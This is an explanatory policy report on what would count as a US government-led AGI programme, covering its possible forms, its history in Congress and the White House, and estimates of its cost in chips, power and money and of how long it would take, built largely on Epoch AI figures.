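# Government funding, private AI labs and the cost of a state-led AGI programme

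## What would count as a government-led AGI programme?

Private companies build and pay for nearly all of the world's most capable AI models. Some American policymakers and analysts want the United States government to lead the work instead, as it led the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary, and so do ideas of what it would mean for a government to lead. The government could regulate an AI company, buy from it, fund it, give it orders or take it over.

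### What it takes to build a frontier system

A frontier system is an AI model among the most capable at a given time. Developers train one by running huge amounts of data through it on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers a little at each step to improve its output. The computing power this takes is called compute. The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest run they knew of in July 2025, for xAI's Grok 3, took about 4 × 10²⁶, nearly twenty times as much.

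It helps to turn such a number into chips. On Berg and Ho's figures, each dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chip buys about 22 billion operations a second, and a training run gets useful work out of roughly 40% of that. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. Divide 4 × 10²⁶ by all three and the answer is about $5.3 billion of chips, running day and night for over three months. (The owner still has the chips afterwards, and newer chips do more per dollar, so this is a sense of scale and not a price for the model.)

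Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Google designs its own, which supplied around a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024, according to Berg and Ho. Companies also build the data centres that house the chips, for their own use or to rent out. xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be very fast for a similar project.

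Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly. In mid-2025 developers planned about 3.4 gigawatts of capacity for a site in Abilene, Texas, and 4.5 gigawatts at Homer City, Pennsylvania. New York City draws 5.7 gigawatts on average. Power companies and the developers' own plants supply the electricity, but the federal government has some say because it grants permits. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a White House web page, lists a July 2025 executive order to speed up permits for data centres.

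The companies also employ most of the researchers who know how to train a frontier system. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports on a workshop of six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. Four of the eleven said that government laboratories are far behind the industry in compute and especially in talent. The report adds that the laboratories were making no effort to catch up.

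Data, the last ingredient, comes mostly from the public internet, along with material that companies license, commission or generate. A congressional advisory body concluded in August 2026 that the leading American AI companies had largely used up the open internet for training, while China was systematically gathering business and industrial data that web crawlers can't reach. The source for this is 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a hostile Chinese rewrite of a Reuters story.

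A government that wanted to lead would therefore start with few chips, buildings or staff of its own, and would have to buy, borrow or commandeer most of what it needed.

### The two-part test

People who talk about an "AI Manhattan Project" often have size in mind. Berg and Ho acknowledge that the phrase isn't entirely clear and define it by three features: the US government starts the project, the project pools private AI resources such as compute, and spending on compute reaches a share of the economy similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. This definition suits their purpose of estimating how large a training run could get, but it doesn't specify who would be in charge.

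*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* has a definition built around exactly that. A project is government-led only if the government does both of the following:

1. It decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model.
2. It acquires the finished model, and so decides how, or whether, to deploy it.

"State-led programme" has this meaning from here on.

Formal authority to start and stop training is enough control, even if a private company does all of the training. Officials need not choose the datasets or supervise the engineers. The government must also have its own copy of the model and be free to use it as it sees fit, though a contractor may keep a copy too. Power to regulate how the contractor uses its copy is not enough.

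The report describes two hypothetical cases that would not count as government-led. In the first, the White House receives a daily report on a leading company's training run, and the president can force the run to stop over a safety or security failure. The president never steps in, and the company trains and deploys its model. This case does not count because the government never acquires the model. In the second, the government has no part in the training, but a law requires any company whose model has certain characteristics, such as militarily important ones, to share a copy with the government. This case does not count either, because the government has no control over the model's development.

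According to the report, a combination of the two laws could count as a state-led programme, even though most people would call each one regulation and the government would buy no chips and hire no researchers. If taxpayers paid for an entire data centre but the company decided when to train and kept the model to itself, that would be a subsidised private project, because the definition depends on the degree of public control rather than the amount of public money.

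Most of what governments ordinarily do with AI companies would not count as a government-led AGI programme. Safety rules and inspections don't give the government a model. An agency that buys access to a finished system had no say over its training. The recipient of a research grant normally runs the work and keeps the results. Buying a complete copy of the model the day after training ends would not count either, though this exclusion is the most open to challenge. Three workshop participants thought the government was more likely to acquire an AI system once it existed and its strategic importance was clear. In that case, the state could hold the most powerful AI in the world without having run a state-led programme.

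The definition is this strict partly because AI could do harm during development as well as after deployment, so influence over both stages matters. The workshop also needed a question with a yes-or-no answer, because "a lot of government involvement" is too vague to assign a clear probability to.

Because "AGI" was too vague to forecast, the participants instead forecast who would build the first system that makes leading AI research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms and model designs, which the report calls AIR-10. In principle, an experiment could test whether a system meets this definition. Teams would be randomly assigned to work either ten weeks without any AI from after 2022 or one week with the new system, and judges would compare the results without knowing which team had which. AIR-10 is narrower than AGI, because a system could speed up AI research tenfold and still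 be poor at much other intellectual work. The participants' average forecast is about this narrower milestone. They gave a 34% chance that a state-led project builds the first AIR-10 system if it arrives in the United States by 2035.

### Five forms it could take

The report sorts state-led projects into five forms. They run here roughly from the least coercive to the most.

In a *consortium*, the government coordinates two or more laboratories in one centralised project, or merges them. The companies might keep paying their own costs, employing their own staff and owning their own property, or public money and a new joint body might take over some or all of that. One participant pointed out that this form may need only coordination, while most of the others would need Congress to approve enormous spending. The report's precedents are the Manhattan Project and ARPANET, the forerunner of the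 internet. The category covers any project with two or more laboratories, however the government came to control each of them, so a consortium can involve coercion.

With a *single contractor*, the government pays one company to build the system. The company employs the researchers and owns the facilities, and the government gets a copy of the model to use as it likes. Lockheed Martin builds fighter jets under much the same arrangement.

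A *government laboratory* would train the model entirely in-house. The public would pay for the work and the state would own the model. The researchers would work either for the government or for an organisation that runs the laboratory on its behalf. Both arrangements exist today. The Navy owns and operates the Naval Research Laboratory, and the Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which a private-sector partner operates.

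*Nationalisation* normally means that the government takes ownership of a private company. The report uses the term more narrowly, for a project that begins at a private laboratory and moves to a government one before it is complete. The company at first pays for the project and employs its staff, and the government then takes over the costs, the ownership and perhaps the staff. The transfer could cover the whole company, the project team and its resources, or only the weights of the partly trained model (the internal numbers that training adjusts). If the government took over the company before the training run began, the project would count as a government laboratory. A project taken over after the run had finished would not count as government-led.

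Under *legal compulsion*, the government uses its legal powers to make a company build the model, and would ordinarily pay for the work. The company keeps its staff, buildings and shareholders. The most likely instrument is Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of others for national defence. The border with contracting is blurry, so this report counts a company as compelled only if the law forces it to accept the contract in the first place. A company that signs under heavy informal pressure still counts as a contractor, as does one that signs willingly and that the government later forces to put that contract ahead of other work.

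Nationalisation could reasonably come last instead, since owners keep their company under compulsion. The report treats both as more coercive than the rest and doesn't rank one above the other.

### How the idea reached Congress

The idea of a government-led AGI programme circulated before it had any official backing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028.

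The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave the idea official backing in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published on 19 November 2024. Congress created the 12-member commission in 2000 to study what trade with China means for national security, and its advice is not binding. The report made 32 recommendations and listed ten as most important. The first of those ten was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members voted for the report, but that vote covered the whole document, not just this item.

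The text is short for such a large proposal. It doesn't give a price for the programme, though it calls for long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and for priority in obtaining supplies. Its definition of AGI also includes two different standards, and a machine could meet the first years before the second. The first is systems "as good as or better than" human abilities in every cognitive domain, and the second is systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

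It is unclear whether the commission's programme would be state-led in the sense above. The word "acquiring" suggests it would meet the second condition, but the recommendation doesn't specify whether the government would acquire its own model or access to someone else's. Nor does it address the first condition, who decides when training starts and stops. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. Depending on how officials wrote those contracts, the result could be a consortium, a single-contractor project or a very large purchase.

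There is no sign that Congress had established or funded such a programme by December 2026. The closest measure it has passed provides for a committee. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2025) to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon, and the annual defence policy act, which became law on 18 December 2025, provided for a similar body. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists its duties as meeting every quarter, drawing up policies for adopting AI, assessing where AI is heading and what adversaries are doing, and reporting to Congress by 31 January 2027. Lawfare likewise describes a group of senior defence officials who forecast, analyse threats and plan for advanced systems. None of these duties involves training or acquiring a model. *Important Asia Provisions in the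 House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the following year's defence bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October 2026.

The commission has continued to cover AI. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November 2026, has chapters on China's use of data and its bid to control the AI supply chain "from wafer to weights". Gibbons (2026) criticises the comparison with the bomb, arguing in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

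The White House describes AI development as a race but has not taken control of it. Its Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, joins federal agencies with companies and national laboratories to apply AI to science. In September 2026, the White House unveiled a "super intelligence" executive order and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Days later, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. A group of senior officials is a state-led programme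 only if it can start and stop a training run and take possession of the resulting model.

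## How much would such a programme cost?

A state-led programme that relied only on legal powers over a private company would cost the Treasury little, because the company would keep paying for the work. Most people who talk about a Manhattan Project for AI have in mind a more expensive programme, in which the government pays for the chips, buildings, electricity, researchers and guards.

Analysts can estimate the cost of such a programme in two ways. The quicker way is to take the share of GDP that the United States spent on a great project in the past and apply it to today's GDP. This shows how much Americans have been willing to spend, but it doesn't account for the price of chips. The slower way is to add up the cost of the parts. This gives a more realistic figure, but it requires assuming how big the computer should be, and nobody knows how much compute AGI would take.

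### What the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost

The Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives a total of $2.2 billion to 1946. The original estimate, for 1942 to 1944, was $148 million.

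TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* (2026) puts the total cost of the Manhattan Project at roughly $36 billion in today's prices. Berg and Ho's figure of $122 billion a year is 0.4% of the present American economy, about the share the project took in its most expensive year. Both figures are reasonable, because they measure different things. The second is much larger, even though it covers a single year, because the economy has grown much faster than prices since the 1940s.

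According to Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo*, adjusting for inflation gives what NASA would spend on the same project today, while scaling by GDP gives what the country would spend if it devoted the same share of its GDP to the project. Dreier estimates that the whole lunar effort, including the Gemini flights and the robotic probes, cost $28 billion at the time, which is equivalent to $326 billion after inflation or $717 billion by share of GDP.

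Inflation adjustments also vary. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, used an index of production-line wages and got $30 billion in 2012 dollars. The Congressional Research Service started from a larger original sum but got only $22 billion in 2008 dollars. It estimates the cost of Apollo alone at $98 billion, also in 2008 dollars, while The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $309 billion in 2025 dollars. The Planetary Society includes about $5 billion, before inflation adjustment, for ground facilities, salaries and overhead, and it uses a NASA index that tracks the cost of aerospace labour and materials.

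The sources disagree about Apollo's share of GDP too. The Congressional Research Service puts the peak at 0.4%, the same as for the Manhattan Project. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) also uses 0.4% for both programmes and converts it to about $100 billion a year. Berg and Ho use 0.8%, or $244 billion, because they count everything NASA spent. By the Congressional Research Service's count, NASA received $4.5 billion in the peak year, 1966, and $3.0 billion of that went to Apollo.

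That explains only part of the gap, since scaling 0.4% up from $3.0 billion to $4.5 billion gives 0.6%. The rest probably comes from different ways of counting NASA's budget. A year's spending can mean what Congress voted, what the agency signed contracts for or what it paid out. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) gives a still smaller figure for Apollo's best year, roughly $42 billion in inflation-adjusted dollars. "Apollo-scale funding" can therefore mean $42 billion, $122 billion or $244 billion a year, and anyone who uses the phrase should specify which figure they mean.

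The old projects are a better guide to where the money would go. Wellerstein found that about 80% of the Manhattan Project's spending went on the plants that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and only 4% on the Los Alamos laboratory. Nearly three-quarters of the total went on construction rather than operation. An AI programme would divide its spending in much the same way, with data centres taking the share that went to the plants.

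### Epoch AI's estimate

Berg and Ho published their estimate in July 2025 through Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. It starts from the GDP share and converts the money into chips, so it joins the two methods. They suppose that the government spends $244 billion a year for three years and then uses everything it has bought for one training run of 100 days. The calculation in their second note goes like this:

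| Step | Multiply by | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget at NASA's peak share of GDP | | $244 billion |
| Part of it left for hardware | 0.8 | $195 billion |
| Three years of purchases, with chips improving 30% a year per dollar | 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 | $779 billion, in chips of 2025 quality |
| Operations per second for each dollar | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10²² per second |
| Seconds in 100 days | 8.64 × 10⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁹ |
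| Share of the chips' top speed that does useful work | 0.4 | 5.9 × 10²⁸ |
| Gain from 8-bit arithmetic | 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The last step includes a doubling because the price-performance figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, and chips handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast, at some loss of precision. The doubling looks safe because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes 8-bit formats as widely used for training at the major laboratories.

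The 0.8 is more generous. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of a typical site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion, or 68%, goes on computing hardware. Using 0.68 instead of 0.8 lowers the result to 1.0 × 10²⁹. But the price per operation looks cautious. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, so 22 billion operations per dollar implies a price of around $45,000 a chip, compared with the $25,000 or so that Aschenbrenner used in 2024. The higher price leaves room for servers and cables, and the two adjustments roughly cancel.

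Every step is a multiplication, so the compute estimate is proportional to the budget. A programme with 0.4% of GDP, the share of either the Manhattan Project or Apollo alone, would get half as much compute, or 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is still about 150 times the compute used to train Grok 3.

Berg and Ho then consider the supply of chips. They estimate that the AI hardware in the United States in mid-2025 was worth about $99 billion after depreciation, and they project that Nvidia's sales will average some $230 billion a year. If one project took over nearly all of that hardware, it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s. (A chip that does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.) They write that this would provide about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days.

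They give no formula for the 3 × 10²⁹ figure, and it is hard to reproduce. Multiplying 27 million chips by 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second each, 8.64 million seconds and the same 40% efficiency gives 1.9 × 10²⁹. To reach 3 × 10²⁹, the chips would need to run at about 64% of top speed. The slip matters little because the headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹, which is between their two estimates and almost exactly what the corrected calculation gives. A run of that size would be about 500 times larger than Grok 3's and 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, and they think it is possible by the end of 2027.

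### Chip prices and pooling

Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out "substantial price effects from increased compute demand". Their budget allots $195 billion a year to hardware. Spending on that scale would have raised prices, since Nvidia's data-centre business took in $115 billion worldwide in the year to January 2025, according to Epoch AI.

The market has since grown, so the government would now be bidding against much richer rivals. TechRadar reports a forecast that four American companies would spend about $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. In the same article, the chief executive of ABB, an electrical equipment maker, warns that there aren't enough people and resources to build it all. The government could use the Defense Production Act to put its orders first, but that wouldn't produce any more chips, so other companies would get fewer.

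If chips cost 50% more, the training run shrinks from 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to 7.9 × 10²⁸. If they cost twice as much, it shrinks to 5.9 × 10²⁸. A national project would still be large in either case, but a government in a hurry could spend the same share of GDP as Apollo-era NASA and get only the compute it had expected to get for half the money.

Pooling could get around the shortage because the project would take over existing chips. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five. The world's stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, so 27 million in the United States two years later no longer looks ambitious.

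The chips could also be hard to obtain. Most frontier developers don't own the ones they use, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the five largest American developers together had access to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A pool of 27 million would have to include many chips that belong to other businesses and are used for other work.

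The developers' own chips are also busy. OpenAI, which has around a billion users, divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and inference (answering users' requests). A project that took all of its chips would stop the product and the company's income for 100 days. If the government left half of the pooled chips with their customers, roughly applying OpenAI's split to everyone, the run would fall to about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The owners would also expect payment, so pooling chips would save time more than money.

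### Is it 7 gigawatts or 18?

The largest error in the estimate is probably in the electricity figure. Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts. They start with a server of eight H100s, which needs 10,200 watts, or 1,275 per chip. They add 10% for cooling and other overheads, allow for hardware that gets 40% more energy-efficient every year, and multiply by a utilisation of 0.4. Without that last factor, the result is 18.5 gigawatts.

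The factor of 0.4 doesn't belong there. In the compute formula, it is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that goes into useful arithmetic. The chip loses the rest while it waits for data from memory or from other chips. It still draws a good deal of power while it waits, so its power use doesn't fall in proportion to the useful work it does.

At 7.4 gigawatts, each of the 27 million H100-equivalents would get 274 watts, including cooling, whereas an H100 is a 700-watt chip. Newer chips use less energy per operation, but not by enough to close the gap. According to figures in the Epoch AI explorer, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 1,090 watts each, down from about 1,550 a year earlier. If efficiency kept improving by roughly 40% a year for two more years, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 15 gigawatts. With no improvement,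 they would need 29.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* also converts power into chips using the installed capacity of a full server, and mentions no discount for utilisation. An Epoch AI model of data-centre costs does apply a utilisation rate, of 71%, because it estimates the electricity bill and a site rarely draws its full capacity. At that rate, the 18.5 gigawatts become an average draw of about 13, but the power plants and the grid connection have to cover the peak. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's 15 million H100 equivalents need more than 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI's chip-sales data counts only the rated power of the chips, and a whole data centre draws about twice as much.

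On Berg and Ho's numbers, the 27 million chips would cost around $790 billion, made up of $99 billion already in place and $230 billion a year for three years. At $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, an 18.5-gigawatt project (about 17 gigawatts of servers after subtracting cooling) would cost roughly $740 billion. A 7.4-gigawatt project would cost about $300 billion, so only the larger project is consistent with the $790 billion estimate.

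So 18 gigawatts is close to right, which weakens Berg and Ho's case that power would be no obstacle. They point out that companies already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plant for 2027, which easily covers 7.4 gigawatts but less than half of 18.5. Spreading the chips over several sites would make the power easier to find but the training run harder to manage.

The correction changes the cost much less. Berg and Ho estimate that 7.4 gigawatts of gas plants would cost about $8 billion. At the same rate, 18.5 gigawatts would cost $20 billion. Even at double that price, to get the turbines sooner, the plants would be a small expense compared with the chips.

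### Buying a cluster and renting one

Estimates of the cost of training a model often differ by a factor of five or more because some cover only a few months' use of the chips, while others cover the full price of buying them. The best-known early discussion is *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a 2024 chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*.

At the time people often said that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. Aschenbrenner objected that this covered only the rent of the chips for the training run. Public estimates were that OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. At $1 per chip per hour for two or three years, that cluster costs around $500 million. He got the same figure from chip prices. The A100s, an older model, were worth about 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each, and chips are about half the cost of a cluster. He argued that nobody could rent one of the world's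 largest clusters for just three months, and that a laboratory needs it for longer anyway, for experiments, failed runs and other models.

He then multiplied by ten every two years:

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost of the largest cluster | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | about $500 million | 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
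| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

Aschenbrenner called these back-of-the-envelope numbers, and the 2026 row has held up well. Quartz (2026) reported that five sites of a gigawatt or more were due to open that year, each of which would cost tens of billions of dollars at any of the prices now quoted. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports a lower forecast from Epoch AI for the end of the decade, with the most expensive data centre costing about $200 billion. Aschenbrenner also thought it fairly likely that a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would be enough for AGI, and that the trillion-dollar cluster would be for whatever came afterwards.

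One part of the argument is out of date, because laboratories now rent compute at enormous scale, though not for terms as short as three months. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has committed about $800 billion to compute, including some $161 billion in five-year leases for Google's chips. A government could sign the same kind of lease, but it would still be paying for most of a chip's useful life.

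The gap between the cost of renting computing hardware and the cost of buying it has widened since GPT-4. In Epoch AI's cost model, a one-gigawatt data centre costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, with the price of the chips and buildings spread over their lifetimes. A hundred-day training run using the whole centre therefore costs $2.3 billion, while building the centre costs around $44 billion. Either figure could fairly be given as the cost of the run, but a government with no chips of its own has to find the larger amount.

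The yearly cost also depends heavily on how soon the chips need replacing. It rises to $13 billion per gigawatt if they last only three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. A programme that aims to stay at the frontier should expect a cost near the top of that range, because chips can become too slow to compete while they still work.

### A worked budget

A private laboratory's accounts show what the costs consist of. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025 and made an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026). These figures imply operating costs of about $12.7 billion, of which compute made up 58%. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives figures for the first half of 2026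 that imply operating costs of $17.0 billion in six months. Of that, $8.9 billion went on compute and $8.0 billion on everything else, including pay, sales staff and lawyers.

OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Both companies spend some of the money on serving customers, an expense that a state-led programme could mostly avoid until it had a model that officials wanted to use.

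Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The budget below has no separate line for experiments because a government that owns its computer can use it all year. A 100-day training run takes up 27% of the year and leaves the rest for experiments.

The three cases spread the cost of buying the chips and buildings evenly over three years. They include a full year's electricity and staff pay each year, which slightly overstates costs in the early years. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year unless a row is labelled otherwise.

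| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server power | 2 gigawatts | 5 gigawatts | 17 gigawatts |
| Price per gigawatt | $35 billion | $44 billion | $55 billion |
| Chips and buildings | 23 | 73 | 312 |
| Electricity | 1 | 3 | 22 |
| Staff, data and other running costs | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Security | 1 | 6 | 40 |
| **Total per year** | **27** | **88** | **390** |
| Share of GDP | 0.09% | 0.29% | 1.3% |
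| H100-equivalents | 3.2 million | 8 million | 27 million |
| Largest 100-day run (FLOP) | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 5.5 × 10²⁸ | 1.9 × 10²⁹ |

The smallest size, two gigawatts, is about what OpenAI had for all purposes at the end of 2025. The largest, 17 gigawatts, is the server power for Berg and Ho's 27 million chips, after the correction. Five gigawatts is a point in between. All the chip counts assume 1.6 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, the ratio implied by Berg and Ho's efficiency projection for hardware bought up to 2027. The estimates for the largest runs assume their 40% efficiency and 8-bit arithmetic.

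The low price per gigawatt comes from the broker Bernstein, whose analysis appears in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). The middle price is Epoch AI's. The high price is the midpoint of Nvidia's $50–60 billion range, and it represents how far prices might rise if the government tried to buy 17 gigawatts at once. Nvidia has an incentive to give a high figure because it is telling investors how much there is to sell. Foxconn, which assembles servers, estimates $47 billion for Nvidia's next generation of chips, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

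For electricity, the low and middle cases use Epoch AI's assumptions of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 14% on top for cooling and other overheads, and an average draw of 71% of capacity. This comes to about $0.6 billion per gigawatt each year. The high case uses Foxconn's figure of $1.3 billion. Over three years, the difference would more than pay for new gas plants.

*Staff.* These figures are assumptions. The low case has 2,000 people at an average of $1 million a year each, including their share of overheads and data, and the middle case has 4,000 people at $1.5 million. The high case uses Anthropic's annualised spending on everything except compute in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's cash pay was lower than this, because the total also covered many other expenses.

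*Security.* This line is also an assumption, and the least certain in the table. It adds 10%, 25% or 50% to the $14 billion per gigawatt for buildings and everything else except computing hardware. The $14 billion figure, from Epoch AI, is reasonable. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts American construction at about $4 billion for 400 megawatts, or $10 billion per gigawatt, and Epoch AI's figure also covers land and electrical equipment. The percentages are guesses at the cost of protecting a site against a foreign intelligence service. Shielded rooms, guards and vetted builders could easily cost more, and a delay while staff wait for security clearance would leave very expensive chips idle.

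The cost depends mainly on the size of the computer. Doubling the pay bill in the middle case adds $6 billion a year, while doubling the computer's power capacity adds more than $80 billion. Chips and buildings make up 83% of the middle budget, about the same share as the Manhattan Project spent on its uranium and plutonium plants. Government salaries may strongly affect whether good researchers would join, but they have little effect on the total.

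Spending the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project would more than cover the middle case, but only a third of the high case, which is also well over NASA's peak. Part of the excess comes from the price assumed per gigawatt. At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion, the high case falls to about $327 billion. For comparison, OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and two more years of such growth would bring it to 17 gigawatts.

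None of the three cases includes a reserve for overruns, though the atomic bomb cost about fifteen times its first estimate. They also leave out the price of buying a company, and Nolan reported that Anthropic alone was aiming for a valuation above $2 trillion. But if the firms in a consortium kept paying their own costs, most of the spending in the first line would stay off the federal budget.

The spending may not stop after three years. Apollo's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and fell as the work moved from development to production and operations, according to The Planetary Society. An AI programme's costs might also fall once the data centres were built. But if AGI hadn't arrived by then, the computers would be going out of date, and the government would have to decide whether to pay for new ones.

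## How long would it take?

Training the final model is one of the shorter steps, and Berg and Ho allow 100 days for it. Before that, the government needs legislation, funding, a site with electricity, chips, cleared staff and a series of trial runs. Past projects give a rough duration for each step.

| Step | How long it has taken, or would take | What can overlap with it |
|---|---|---|
| Law and money | 5 months for a bill on a committee, 8 months to launch funding for an existing mission | Design work and talks with suppliers |
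| Building and fitting out a data centre | 4 months at the fastest, 16 months normally very fast | Power, chip orders, clearances |
| Power | About 5 years for past plants above 3 gigawatts | Everything up to the largest runs |
| Chips | 3 years of purchases on Berg and Ho's plan | Construction, trial runs on the first deliveries |
| Staff clearances | About 8 months for top secret | Construction, unclassified research |
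| Trial runs | Nearly 2 years for the industry's step from GPT-4 to Grok 3 | Construction, but the largest trials have to follow one another |
| Final training | 100 days | Very little, since it needs most of the chips |

Congress can act quickly when little money is involved. It provided for an AGI steering committee five months after Senator Rounds introduced his bill. Funding the Genesis Mission, the White House's programme for applying AI to science, took longer. Burt (2026) reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that the Department of Energy launched $5 billion of funding for it in July 2026, eight months after the mission began. That is less than a fifth of one year's spending in the smallest of the three budgets above. A department can move faster by using money it already has, but this causes disputes. Zhang (2026) describes in *Genesis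 Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* how Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has had to rebut reports that his office was diverting research funds to it.

Researchers can be stuck waiting for security clearances even when the building is ready. In late 2024, a contractor's top-secret clearance took about eight months on average. Researchers could do unclassified work in the meantime, so the wait needn't delay the programme unless officials classify everything from the first day.

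### Power and chips

The five-year figure for large power plants comes from an earlier Epoch AI report. Berg and Ho think construction could go much faster with government backing, and they cite a group of very large gas plants in Egypt as evidence. They also suggest that the government could avoid building plants by taking electricity from existing ones near Abilene or Homer City and leaving the surrounding region to make up the difference. Raising either site to 7.4 gigawatts would use about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's, and they write that "locals would barely feel the impact".

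That is harder to believe at the corrected figure of about 18.5 gigawatts, and people would notice the extra demand. On the same assumptions about planned capacity, the Texas site would need another 15 gigawatts, or roughly 10% of the state's capacity, and the Pennsylvania site would need 14 gigawatts, or 29%.

*The Universal Bottleneck* (Saville, 2026) gives a much more pessimistic view of the physical side. Saville, an engineer who runs the manufacturing company CloudNC, estimates that even a wartime mobilisation would need at least three to five years to clear most of the bottlenecks. Large electrical transformers take 128 to 160 weeks to arrive. Gas turbines have a seven-year backlog, which an all-out effort might cut to four or five years. Each turbine blade is a single crystal of metal that takes two or three days to solidify, and a new foundry needs two or three years to get its rejection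 rate down. For chips, Saville allows three to four years to build a factory and ramp up production. Doubling the supply of the machines that print the most advanced chips would take five to seven years, because their mirrors take so long to polish.

Saville's figures are one engineer's estimates, and most of them concern how fast an industry can grow. A single project with legal priority wouldn't have to wait for that growth, because it could take the next transformer off the production line and make another customer wait longer. The figures therefore give good reason to doubt that the country could quickly have many more chips and turbines in total, but weaker reason to doubt that the government could quickly gather a large share of those that already exist.

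### Epoch AI's two claims about time

Berg and Ho claim that a full national project, with Apollo-scale funding and most American AI chips under one organisation, could bring a training run planned for about 2030 forward to the end of 2027. They also claim that pooling existing compute would save about a year without other substantial help.

Both claims depend on how fast training runs were already growing. The earlier Epoch AI report had examined whether compute could keep growing fourfold a year until a run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of the decade. Grok 3, trained with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, came out in February 2025. At fourfold a year, a run 500 times larger would follow about four and a half years later, in the middle of 2029, and the 3 × 10²⁹ run around the end of that year. Reaching that scale by the end of 2027 would therefore save about two years. Pooling multiplies the largest project's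 compute by four or five, which is about one year's growth.

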